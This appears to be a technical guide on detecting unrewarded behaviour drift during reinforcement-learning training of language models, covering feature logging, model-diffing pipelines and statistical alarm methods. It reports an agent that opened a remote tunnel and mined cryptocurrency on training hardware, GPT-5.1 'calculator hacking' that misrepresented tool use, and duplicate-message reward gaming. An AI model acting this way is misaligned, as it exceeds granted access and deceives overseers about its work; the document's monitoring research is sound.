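The sandbox's records show what happened, while a program's text shows only what it might do on the network, and a model's account of its work can be wrong. The records can include the time, destination and amount of data for each connection, the process that opened it, and the program and arguments for each shell command. The recorder should run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change or delete its entries.

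*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case in which a security system, rather than training curves, first alerted a team to a problem during training. The team was training ROME, an agent model for software work, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

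The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team matched the firewall's timestamps against its training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular rollouts in which the agent called tools and ran code. The logs showed that the model started the actions itself. In one case it opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address, and it also used the training hardware for mining. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

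The matching step would have been unnecessary if every network record had carried its rollout's ID, which is easy to arrange when each rollout has its own sandbox. Such records would also have helped show whether the behavior became more common during training. The team attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning but reports no rates for successive checkpoints.

### Idioms, products and words

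A coding idiom is a habitual way of writing code, such as catching every error and ignoring it, or turning off the certificate check on a secure connection. Each idiom needs its own rule over the syntax tree, such as one that matches calls that open a connection with certificate verification disabled.

For cited sources, the extractor reduces each link's host name to its registered domain, so that `news.example.co.uk` counts as `example.co.uk`. It has to resolve shortened links first. Product names are harder to extract because they have aliases and are often ordinary words too. "Amazon", for example, can mean a shop, a cloud provider or a river.

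In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured whether models choose services from their own maker's ecosystem. They wrote keyword rules for each provider's libraries and interfaces, then had two people label 400 outputs from a pool of 60,845. The two agreed on 93.25% of them. The researchers then settled the disagreements and refined the rules until they matched 99.5% of the labels. Because the rules were refined on those same labels, their accuracy on new outputs is probably somewhat lower.

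An output that mentioned $k$ ecosystems gave each a score of $1/k$, which stops long answers from counting several times. The rules couldn't assign 3% of the directly generated outputs and 7% of the files from agents to any ecosystem. A shift in this unassigned share could look like drift in a product's rate, so the share needs a chart too.

Small error rates matter a lot for rare features. If an extractor catches a share $s$ of true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then a feature with the true rate $p$ has the measured rate

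$$\tilde{p} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose the extractor catches every true case but wrongly flags 0.5% of other outputs. A rise in the true rate from 0.1% to 0.3% then appears as a rise from 0.6% to 0.8%. The size of the increase is correct only if the false-positive rate $f$ stays constant, and a new writing style could easily change $f$. This is a good reason to prefer parsers to language-model judges for rare features, and to record the extractor's version and rerun the extractor on the stored reference outputs whenever a rule changes.

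For products, the log should separate what the model uses from what it only names. Amplifying counts picks, recommendations and mentions separately. Fable 5 picked LaunchDarkly, a service for switching software features on and off, in 0% of the relevant answers but recommended it as an alternative in 27%. Twist and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models to rank programming languages for a project and then had them write the code. The model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

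Product choices also depend on the setting. In experiments by Catal and colleagues, models with a commercial affiliation chose their own ecosystem more often than unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points when they wrote code directly and up to 39.2 points when they worked as agents. A developer who tested product choices only with single questions could miss much of the effect.

Length and formatting are simpler to measure. Token counts are more useful when split into reasoning, code, prose and tool calls, and when logged as percentiles as well as an average. A Markdown parser can count headings, lists and tables. For vocabulary, the extractor can store a count of every word, so that researchers can later check words they hadn't listed in advance.

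### What to divide by

The same events can produce a flat chart or a steep one depending on the denominator. A rate per rollout suits events that matter even if they happen only once, such as a connection to an unknown server. A rate per solution suits choices such as which library a program imports. A rate per thousand words is better for vocabulary. If replies double in length and the model uses a word at the same density, the word's count per reply also doubles, which looks like a new verbal habit.

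The count of a coding idiom should be divided by the number of places where the idiom could have appeared. For example, the number of disabled certificate checks should be divided by the number of secure connections in the code, because otherwise a batch of networking tasks would look like a decline in security.

Averages can also hide how concentrated a feature is. In Twist and Zhang's data, 345 code changes added 2,128 dependencies, an average of about six each, and much of the variety came from a few changes that set up entire projects. A handful of such tasks could double the average number of dependencies per rollout while barely changing the share of rollouts that add any.

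Files from one agent rollout aren't independent either. Catal and colleagues had agents write repositories of ten files, some unrelated in function. With the most persistent model, when the first file used the affiliated ecosystem, 90.3% of the later unrelated files used it too. Counting all ten files as separate decisions would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, so I'd count each rollout once.

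A less obvious trap is to count only solutions that pass. Suppose that 0.1% of solutions always use the rare library, and that at the reference 60% of solutions with the common library pass but only 20% of those with the rare one. The rare library's share of passing solutions is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.2}{0.999 \times 0.6 + 0.001 \times 0.2} \approx 0.033\%$$

If training later brings both pass rates to 90%, this share triples to 0.1%, even though the model chooses the library as often as before. The share of all solutions is therefore the safer main measure, with the share of passing solutions logged beside it. Storing counts instead of percentages lets the developer change the denominator later.

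### The log record

The basic unit is one record per rollout. The values below come from the invented coding environment.

| Field | Example | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Run and checkpoint | Run 12, step 400 | Places the output in time |
| Environment and version | Shop reports, version 3, file hash | Reveals when a supplier changed something |
| Task and rollout IDs | Task 8817, rollout 5 of 8 | Links the record to sandbox logs and to its group |
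| Slice labels | Time zones, after a tool call | Allows separate counts |
| Prompt source | Training rollout | Keeps different kinds of prompt apart |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, limit of 4,096 tokens | Rules out a change of settings |
| Reward and advantage | 1, +0.58 | Shows whether training favored the feature |
| Features | Imports, domains, commands, lengths, word counts | The measurements |
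| Extractor version and errors | Version 7, no parse errors | Separates drift from a change of method |
| Location of the full text | Path to the stored rollout | Lets someone read the output |

A slice is a subset of prompts or rollouts that the developer counts separately, such as all requests that involve time zones. Separate counts can expose a rare import that appears only in one uncommon type of request. Labels such as a task's topic are best set before training, so that nobody defines a slice to fit a suspicious result.

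Sampling settings are worth logging because they can change a feature without any training. Temperature, for instance, controls how random the choice of each token is. Twist and colleagues noticed that the models with higher default temperatures used a wider variety of libraries when starting projects. Those models were also the closed-source ones, so temperature may not be the whole cause. Still, a developer who changed it halfway through a run would have trouble interpreting the import charts.

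A program can add up the counts in these records for each combination of checkpoint, environment and slice. For example, one row might show that at step 400, in the shop reports environment, 30 of 10,000 solutions across all tasks used the rare library. If the word counts are in a separate file, a record might take about 2 kilobytes, so a million rollouts would need about 2 gigabytes. The full texts take much more space, but without them the developer can't later measure a feature that nobody thought to log.

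### Training rollouts, fixed panels and replayed conversations

Training rollouts require no extra sampling and show behavior in each environment directly. However, the mix of tasks changes during a run, and rollouts provide little evidence about requests outside the training tasks. They are best for finding where a change is happening and when it began.

A fixed panel is a set of prompts that every checkpoint answers under the same settings. In a small example, Amplifying ran the same prompts, covering 20 categories of tool, three times on each of four starter projects, and reset the project after every prompt. This produced 810 responses per model. Because the prompts were identical, a change in what users asked for can't explain the rise in custom code. Amplifying had to repeat one project's runs because of contamination. A panel should include prompts from outside the training environments,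 since habits can spread beyond them, and the developer has to keep the panel out of the training data. If a prompt lists several products to choose from, their order should rotate, as it did in the study by Catal and colleagues, so that a preference for the first item isn't mistaken for a brand preference.

A panel leaves out things that real users ask for but its author didn't imagine. A developer with a released model can replay real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders with fixed instructions then counted instances of 20 kinds of undesired behavior in the replies, and after release the same graders counted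 them in real traffic.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its simulation method could apply to "any deployment-time model property", which would include imports and cited domains. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, but a feature that appears in 0.3% of messages is 600 times as common as that.

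An automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations from the replays also found "calculator hacking", which wasn't on the list. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The audit was retrospective, so it shows only that OpenAI could have found the behavior before release. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, but a feature log could track it by counting browser calls whose query is arithmetic.

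Calculator hacking was also the method's worst failure. Williams and colleagues forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in the previous model to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. Instead it tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, they used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real behavior. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, including how tools behaved. With a perfect replay system, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

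The sensible way to measure drift is to replay the same conversations with the frozen reference and the new checkpoint on the same system, and never to compare a replay with production figures. Some of the replay system's errors will then affect both models alike. Using the same conversations also matters because traffic varies so much. In this study, the typical behavior's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may account for some of that.

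Tools are the hardest part to replay, because a checkpoint shouldn't act on live systems and the files it would have seen may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. When a GPT-5.4-based judge had to pick the real rollout from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked these aids. The log can record which server the agent tried to contact, but imitated tools produce no real traffic for a firewall to catch.

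Developers without production traffic can use public conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold with 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI traffic. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and few involve tool use, so they are a better source for vocabulary and recommendations than for agent behavior.

A reasonable schedule would be to log every training rollout, run the panel at each saved checkpoint, and reserve the replays for checkpoints that might be released.

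### What existing tools record

Common training frameworks log few of these features by default. Even the length chart in Hugging Face's trainer leaves out tokens from tools, so an agent could start pulling in far more outside text without changing the chart. *Training Metrics*, in the documentation for the RLinf framework, lists advantages, rewards, success rates and episode length, but no imports or domains.

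Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, comes closer to the log record above. According to the company's *RL Training Outputs*, Tinker writes one record per rollout with the training iteration, group, tags, rewards and details of each step. An environment can also report its own metrics, which makes adding features convenient, but if an outside supplier wrote the environment, the developer should compute the features independently. By default, Tinker saves the full text of only four groups of rollouts per iteration. With eight rollouts per group, that is 32 texts, so an import in 0.3% of solutions would appear in the saved texts about once in ten iterations.

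Automatic warnings are at an early stage. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the March announcement of a major release of its training library, lists a warning that a model is "drifting off-distribution" among the plans for later versions.

Hugging Face had already added a set of diagnostics from Microsoft in January. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the team developed them because, in long training runs with tools, the usual averages could stay steady while problems built up in a small part of the data. The team therefore measured text the model wrote before any tool call separately from text it wrote afterward.

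The tracked metric was the 95th percentile, across tokens, of the absolute log ratio between a token's probability under the current model and under a reference model. It stayed level or fell in text without tool calls but kept growing in text after tool calls, while the reward, loss, entropy and overall KL divergence showed nothing unusual.

Their explanation is that a tool's output puts the model in situations that the reference model rarely met, where it gives many plausible next tokens a very low probability. The noise in the updates grows with the average square of the ratio:

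$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat{g}] \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the estimated update, $a$ is the next token and $s$ is everything before it. A token whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55 has a squared ratio of 1.21, while one that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a squared ratio of 100, so a few tokens like the second can dominate. When the team restricted what the tools could return, the growth largely stopped. The published experiments were small and short, and Microsoft presents them as evidence for the pattern but does not claim exact thresholds.

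These diagnostics are meant to detect unstable training and don't count imports or domains, but the same split is useful for unrewarded features. Text after a tool call depends partly on what the tool returned, so a library name may come from a web page the agent has just read. A feature's overall rate can also change because the mix of the two kinds of text shifts. Suppose the rare library appears in 0.1% of solutions written without a tool call and 0.5% of those written after one. If the share written after a tool call grows from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 0.14% to 0.30%, even though neither separate rate has changed.

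## How can a change be found that nobody thought to log?

A fixed list of features can only reveal changes that somebody expected. To find others, a developer can give the same prompts to two checkpoints and look for systematic differences between the answers. Researchers call this model diffing, and most recent methods produce short statements in plain language, such as "the newer model uses more tables."

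### Two ways to compare answers

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested the two main approaches on the same data. Both models answered each of 1,000 WildChat prompts once.

One pipeline has a language model read the answers, much as *VibeCheck* (2024) did:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
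2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same topic. It then groups differences with similar meanings into clusters.
3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most differences in the cluster pointed to. If fewer than 65% point to the same model, it discards the cluster.

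The other pipeline comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Each component tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs. The autoencoder here belongs to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the developer needs only the text of the answers:

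1. The reader model processes each prompt and answer, and the program records how strongly each component responds at its peak within the answer.
2. The program counts the share of each model's answers in which a component is active, and keeps the components with the largest differences.
3. Gemini labels these components after seeing examples of text that does and doesn't activate them.
4. Gemini combines the labels into 40 hypotheses.

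Jiang and colleagues found that comparisons using only language models cost two to eight times as much. The autoencoder is especially economical for comparing many models, because the reader processes each model's answers only once. This would also help with a long series of checkpoints.

### Why the test needs new prompts

Either pipeline can report a difference that is due to chance. Suppose that none of the autoencoder's 65,536 components has really changed and that each is active in 5% of answers. With 1,000 answers per model, a component's measured rate will typically differ between the models by about 1 percentage point by chance, but the largest difference across all components will be around 4 points. The pipeline selects these extreme cases, so most of the apparent change would disappear on new prompts.

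Kempf and colleagues therefore tested the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts, which neither pipeline had used. A Gemini judge saw each hypothesis with both answers in random order, and chose the answer that fitted better or neither. It didn't know which model the hypothesis was supposed to describe. If the judge picks the predicted model in $n_+$ of $n$ pairs and the other model in $n_-$, the frequency and accuracy of the hypothesis are

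$$f = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{acc} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Frequency measures how often the behavior appears in either answer, and accuracy measures how reliably it identifies the predicted model. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. The hypothesis that a preview version of Gemini used more tables had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5% (55 correct choices in 57 pairs).

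Earlier work combined the two measures into a single score, roughly $f\,(2\,\text{acc} - 1)$. A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time. The first is much more useful for monitoring because a developer can quickly find the relevant answers and read them.

### What the pipelines found

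| Models compared | Change | Language-model pipeline | Autoencoder pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview | Tables: 0.7% to 13.9% of answers | Found | Found |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview | LaTeX equations: 5.2% to 11.1% | Found indirectly | Found |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | More harmful advice | Found | Found |
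| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Average length: 495.8 to 68.1 tokens | Found | Missed |
| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume a female user | Assumption about the user's gender | Missed | Missed |

The researchers used the pipelines' output to decide what to look for, then counted directly to get the percentages for tables and LaTeX. The only sign of the mathematics in the language-model pipeline's output was a statement that the stable version lacked advanced formatting.

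The autoencoder pipeline probably missed the drop in Qwen's response length because it records whether a component was active, not how much text there was. This isn't a strict limit, since the pipeline did detect shorter answers from Gemma. Its hypotheses were generally closer to the text than those of the language-model pipeline. For the new tables, its hypothesis referred to pipe and hyphen characters, while the language-model pipeline's hypothesis was that the preview used tables to organize information. A hypothesis about characters is easier to turn into a count.

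Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, and the hypotheses about tables got the lowest possible score. A developer looking for drift probably shouldn't filter hypotheses by such ratings, because a change in the code's imports could seem just as uninteresting.

The gender assumption went unnoticed because it rarely appeared in the answers. The trained Gemma assumed a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out this assumption. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models.

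### Rare changes need the right prompts

The rare import would be just as hard to find. If its rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, 1,000 programs from each checkpoint would contain about one example before the rise and three after. The language-model pipeline would have almost nothing to cluster, and the autoencoder pipeline would rank the 0.2-point change far below the 4-point changes that chance can produce in other features.

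If the whole rise came from one unusual kind of request, it would be much easier to find by comparing the checkpoints on those requests alone, because a random sample of 1,000 tasks might include only about two of them.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, show how much the results depend on the prompts. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. When the prompts were statements about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed the test on held-out prompts. When the prompts asked the model to complete passages about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, and those 10 or so described vaguer and less accurate answers.

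Another option is to let an agent write the prompts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built one that questions two models for up to ten turns and reports a difference only if it appears again in further samples. When asked for a fast program to compute Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used matrix exponentiation and Gemini 3 Pro used fast doubling. Both methods work, so this choice is much like the one between the two libraries.

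The agent was better at finding a behavior than at finding what triggered it. In one test, a model switched its Python indentation between two and four spaces when a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but missed that mentions of animals triggered it.

It also missed Gemma's gender assumption. The team attributes this to the test model's training, which had caused many other changes that were easier to notice. But ordinary reinforcement learning also changes many things at once, so a developer can't expect a planted behavior to be the most obvious difference.

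### A reinforcement learning run

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of pipeline to a training run. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate by message, and looked for behaviors that changed over 25 training batches.

In some phases of the game, the reward included 0.02 points per message, and the researchers found through an autoencoder component that the agent was sending duplicate messages. While investigating, they noticed that it had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They counted both kinds of duplicate with text patterns and confirmed that they had become more common late in the run. A feature list based on the reward would have included messages but probably not diary entries.

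To test their hypotheses, they asked a language model which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. The hint helped significantly for 26 of 29 groups of related components, 9 of 20 single components and 3 of 14 hypotheses from language-model summaries. The summary hypotheses were at a disadvantage because they often described strategy over a whole game, while the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. But three experts had rated these hypotheses the most helpful of all, so a hypothesis that sounds useful still needs to be tested.

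### Comparing probabilities

A developer who has both checkpoints can also compare the probabilities they give to each token. Kempf and colleagues tried this with the two Gemini versions by scoring each position in an answer as

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

where KL is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are their entropies. The score is highest where both models are confident but disagree. It mostly picked out formatting, such as whether an equation began with one dollar sign or two.

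This ranking would put the rare import far down the list. The score is about 40 where one model writes two dollar signs 99% of the time and the other does so 1% of the time, but about 0.05 where the probability of the rare library rises from 0.1% to 0.3%.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses probabilities in a way better suited to rare choices. Both models read existing text, and the program records the probability each gives to every word. A sparse autoencoder then groups words by their context and these probabilities, and a language model labels the groups. One group contained the word "were" in phrases such as "if you were".

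BehaviorBox keeps a group if the median difference in log-probability is above 1, even if the probabilities are tiny. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is a difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so it would just qualify, as long as the text included enough programs that import the rare library. The developer wouldn't have to wait for the model to write such programs. But a model's predictions for other people's code may differ from what it writes itself, so the developer would still need to check the finding by counting imports in generated programs.

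### Reading the models' internals

A model's internal activity might reveal a tendency that its sampled answers don't show. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of components for two models. Each component has a separate vector for each model. If these vectors have lengths $a$ in the first model and $b$ in the second, the ratio $a/(a+b)$ is near 0.5 when the models share the component and near 1 when only the first model uses it.

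Standard crosscoders tend to miss differences between models, because a shared component helps reconstruct both models' activity, while one that belongs to a single model helps reconstruct only that model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some components for each model. In a synthetic test, this recovered more of the true differences but generally produced more false ones.

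The problem is worse when training has changed something small. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a term to the training objective that rewards components for explaining the difference between the two models' activity. In ten models deliberately trained to have quirks, they found components that could strengthen or weaken the quirk. The method did about as well as a simpler one that examines activity differences directly. It used about 200 million tokens of training data per comparison, which is a lot to repeat for every checkpoint.

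In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single autoencoder on the starting model and all later checkpoints, so that each component kept its meaning throughout. In a small model learning mathematics, only about ten components changed substantially. Those for arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and paragraph breaks became more active, while those for the things and units in the problem became less active. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 steps, which is a good reason to make the first comparison early in a run.

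### Discover on one sample, count on another

Hypotheses from any of these methods still need to be tested. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined methods in which a language model both proposes behavior patterns and judges which are real. Between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The researchers then used half of the queries to find patterns and half to test them, correcting for the number of tests. This reduced the share of false patterns to around the 10% target, but the methods also found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

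For a training run, the procedure could be:

1. Choose prompts from every environment and important slice, and split them into two halves before looking at any answers. All answers to one prompt should stay in the same half, as Pope and colleagues arranged, because they resemble one another.
2. On the discovery half, compare the frozen reference with the new checkpoint, using the same sampling settings. Then compare two sets of answers from the frozen reference alone. Any difference reported there is a false alarm.
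3. Turn each plausible hypothesis into something a program can count. For example, "uses tables for clarity" becomes the share of answers with at least one Markdown table. A hypothesis about harmful advice may need a language-model judge with fixed instructions, and a person should check some of its decisions.
4. Fix the rule, the denominator and the expected direction, and only then count the feature in the other half.
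5. Add the features that pass to the log, and run their extractors on stored rollouts from earlier checkpoints to see when and in which environment each change began.

The test sample can be much larger than the discovery sample, because counting a known feature takes far less compute than having a language model read every answer. If someone notices a rare library in three of 1,000 programs, a parser can check for it in 10,000 new programs from each checkpoint.

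## When is a change larger than chance?

Suppose a parser finds the rare library in 10 of 10,000 programs from the frozen reference and in 30 of 10,000 from a later checkpoint. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 450 comparisons. That is good evidence of a change if the developer made only one comparison. But monitoring a training run can involve millions of comparisons, and 10,000 programs may provide far fewer than 10,000 independent observations.

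### Rollouts needed for one comparison

Two error rates determine how large a sample the developer needs. The significance level $\alpha$ is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and the power is the chance of an alarm when the rate has really moved from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The number of independent rollouts needed from each checkpoint is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

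where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5% and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.00399}{0.002^2} \approx 7{,}800$$

Smaller shifts take many more rollouts to detect because the formula squares the size of the shift. Detecting a rise to only 0.2% would take about 23,500 rollouts per checkpoint.

The developer samples the frozen reference only once, so it makes sense to use many more rollouts for it. If the reference rate is known almost exactly, around 4,000 rollouts from each later checkpoint are enough. An alarm at nine or more uses would then go off 2% of the time at the old rate and 85% of the time at the new one. A large reference sample also prevents a reference count that is low by chance, which would make every later checkpoint seem to have drifted.

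### Many comparisons at once

A log with 10,000 features (mostly packages and words), 50 environments and 100 checkpoints allows 50 million comparisons. About 2.5 million of them would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if the model never changed.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's rule, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole set at or below 5%.

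| Comparisons | Significance level for each | Rollouts per checkpoint to tell 0.1% from 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 7,800 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 24,000 |
| 50 million | 1 in 1 billion | 48,000 |

Correcting for 50 million comparisons instead of 1,000 only doubles the sample needed, because the probability of a chance deviation falls very quickly as the deviation gets larger.

Still, Bonferroni's rule is stricter than most monitoring needs. A developer who reads every flagged case can live with a few false alarms, provided that most alarms are real. False discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged comparisons. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a program sorts the $m$ comparisons by p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed). It then finds the largest rank $k$ for which

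$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags the first $k$ comparisons, where $q$ is the tolerable share of false alarms. Suppose the procedure flags 5,000 of the 50 million with $q$ at 5%. The cutoff is then 5 in a million, telling 0.1% from 0.3% takes about 29,000 rollouts, and around 250 of the flagged changes are false. Madras and colleagues controlled the same quantity when they tested reported behavior patterns.

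The cutoff depends on how many other features in the same pool have changed. If training shifts thousands of harmless formatting habits, $k$ grows, and the cutoff loosens for every feature in that pool. I would therefore test network calls and new dependencies separately from vocabulary and formatting. The pool of network calls and dependencies also has far fewer comparisons, so even Bonferroni's rule may be practical there.

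### Rollouts for the same prompt count for less

All of these sample sizes assume independent rollouts, but rollouts for the same prompt tend to resemble each other. For example, most rollouts for a task involving time zones might use the rare library, while rollouts for other tasks never do.

If the model produces $m$ rollouts per prompt and the correlation between two rollouts for the same prompt is $\rho$, the effective sample size is

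$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

With 16 rollouts per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is $1 + 15 \times 0.3 = 5.5$. A sample of 10,000 rollouts is then only as informative about the rate as about 1,800 independent ones, and the number of rollouts needed rises from the 7,800 in the first calculation to about 43,000. If each rollout came from a different prompt, 7,800 would still be enough, so a fixed panel should have many prompts and few rollouts per prompt.

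A developer who has to use training rollouts can calculate the feature's share for each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. It also helps to give both checkpoints the same prompts, because the developer can then subtract one checkpoint's share from the other's on each prompt. This removes differences between tasks that affect both checkpoints equally.

### Repeated looks at a run

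A developer who tests a fresh sample from each of 100 checkpoints at the 5% level can expect about five false alarms per feature and is almost certain to get at least one. False alarms also become more likely within a single checkpoint if the developer keeps adding rollouts and retesting until the result looks significant. Testing at five equally spaced points as the sample grows raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%, and testing at 20 points raises it to about 25%.

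According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has become the standard test in industry monitoring tools for continuous measures such as reply length. It compares two whole distributions, and its error rate holds only if the sample size is chosen in advance.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compared pairs of samples from the same model, repeating the test after every batch of 25 until they reached 4,000. For two of three models, 2 of 24 runs (8.3%) ended in a false alarm. With so few runs, the experiment is better evidence that repeated testing raises the false alarm rate than of how much it does.

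### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated checks. It adds up evidence across checkpoints, so a small shift that persists eventually triggers an alarm even if no single checkpoint looks unusual. E. S. Page introduced the method in a 1954 paper. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that such alarms should become a central tool for monitoring deployed models.

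*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) writes the chart as

$$G_t = \max\!\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + S_t - \mu_0 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

where $S_t$ is the new measurement, $\mu_0$ its average at the reference and $\delta$ the shift that the chart should catch. $G$ starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a level $h$. With no change, each step lowers $G$ by $\delta/2$ on average, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero. After a shift of size $\delta$, each step raises it by $\delta/2$ on average.

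Suppose that each checkpoint writes 2,000 programs, all for different prompts. The average count of rare imports is 2 at a rate of 0.1% and 6 at 0.3%. So $\mu_0$ is 2, $\delta$ is 4, and each checkpoint adds its count minus 4 to $G$, which can't fall below 0. If six checkpoints have counts of 1, 3, 2, 5, 7 and 6, then $G$ goes through 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 and 6. With $h$ at 4, the alarm goes off at the sixth checkpoint, where $G$ first exceeds $h$.

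If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which is the usual model for rare events, the chart performs as follows:

| Alarm level $h$ | Average checkpoints until a false alarm | Average checkpoints to detect a rise to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 8 | 300,000 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 million | 6 |

Raising the threshold $h$ by one makes false alarms about 3.5 times rarer but delays detection by only half a checkpoint. Smaller shifts take longer to detect. At $h = 4$, detecting a rise to 0.2% takes about 12 checkpoints.

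These figures depend heavily on the reference rate. If the developer recorded a reference rate of 0.10% but the true rate was 0.12%, the average time to a false alarm at $h = 8$ falls from about 300,000 checkpoints to about 18,000. A reference sample of 100,000 programs would usually give an estimate within 0.02 percentage points of the true rate.

Alarm levels also don't carry over well from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules on GPT-4o-mini for detecting a decline within long conversations, then applied them unchanged to two open models. A CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 declining conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught more, but it also raised alarms in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 stable conversations. A developer should therefore set the level using rollouts from the model being monitored.

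### Testing by betting

Richter and colleagues' own test allows the developer to look after every prompt without raising the false alarm rate. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the two models behave alike:

1. The reference model and the new model answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives each answer a value between 0 and 1. For an import, the score is simply 1 or 0.
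2. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier prompts, places a bet on how the two scores will differ.
3. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each prompt multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 if the bet was right and below 1 if it was wrong.
4. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level.

If $b_t$ is the reference model's score and $b'_t$ the new model's, the wealth after prompt $t$ is

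$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the models that the developer is willing to ignore. The exact test sets it to zero. In that test, if the models behave alike, the factor averages 1 whatever the network bets, so no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of reaching 20 times the starting money to 5%, however long the betting goes on.

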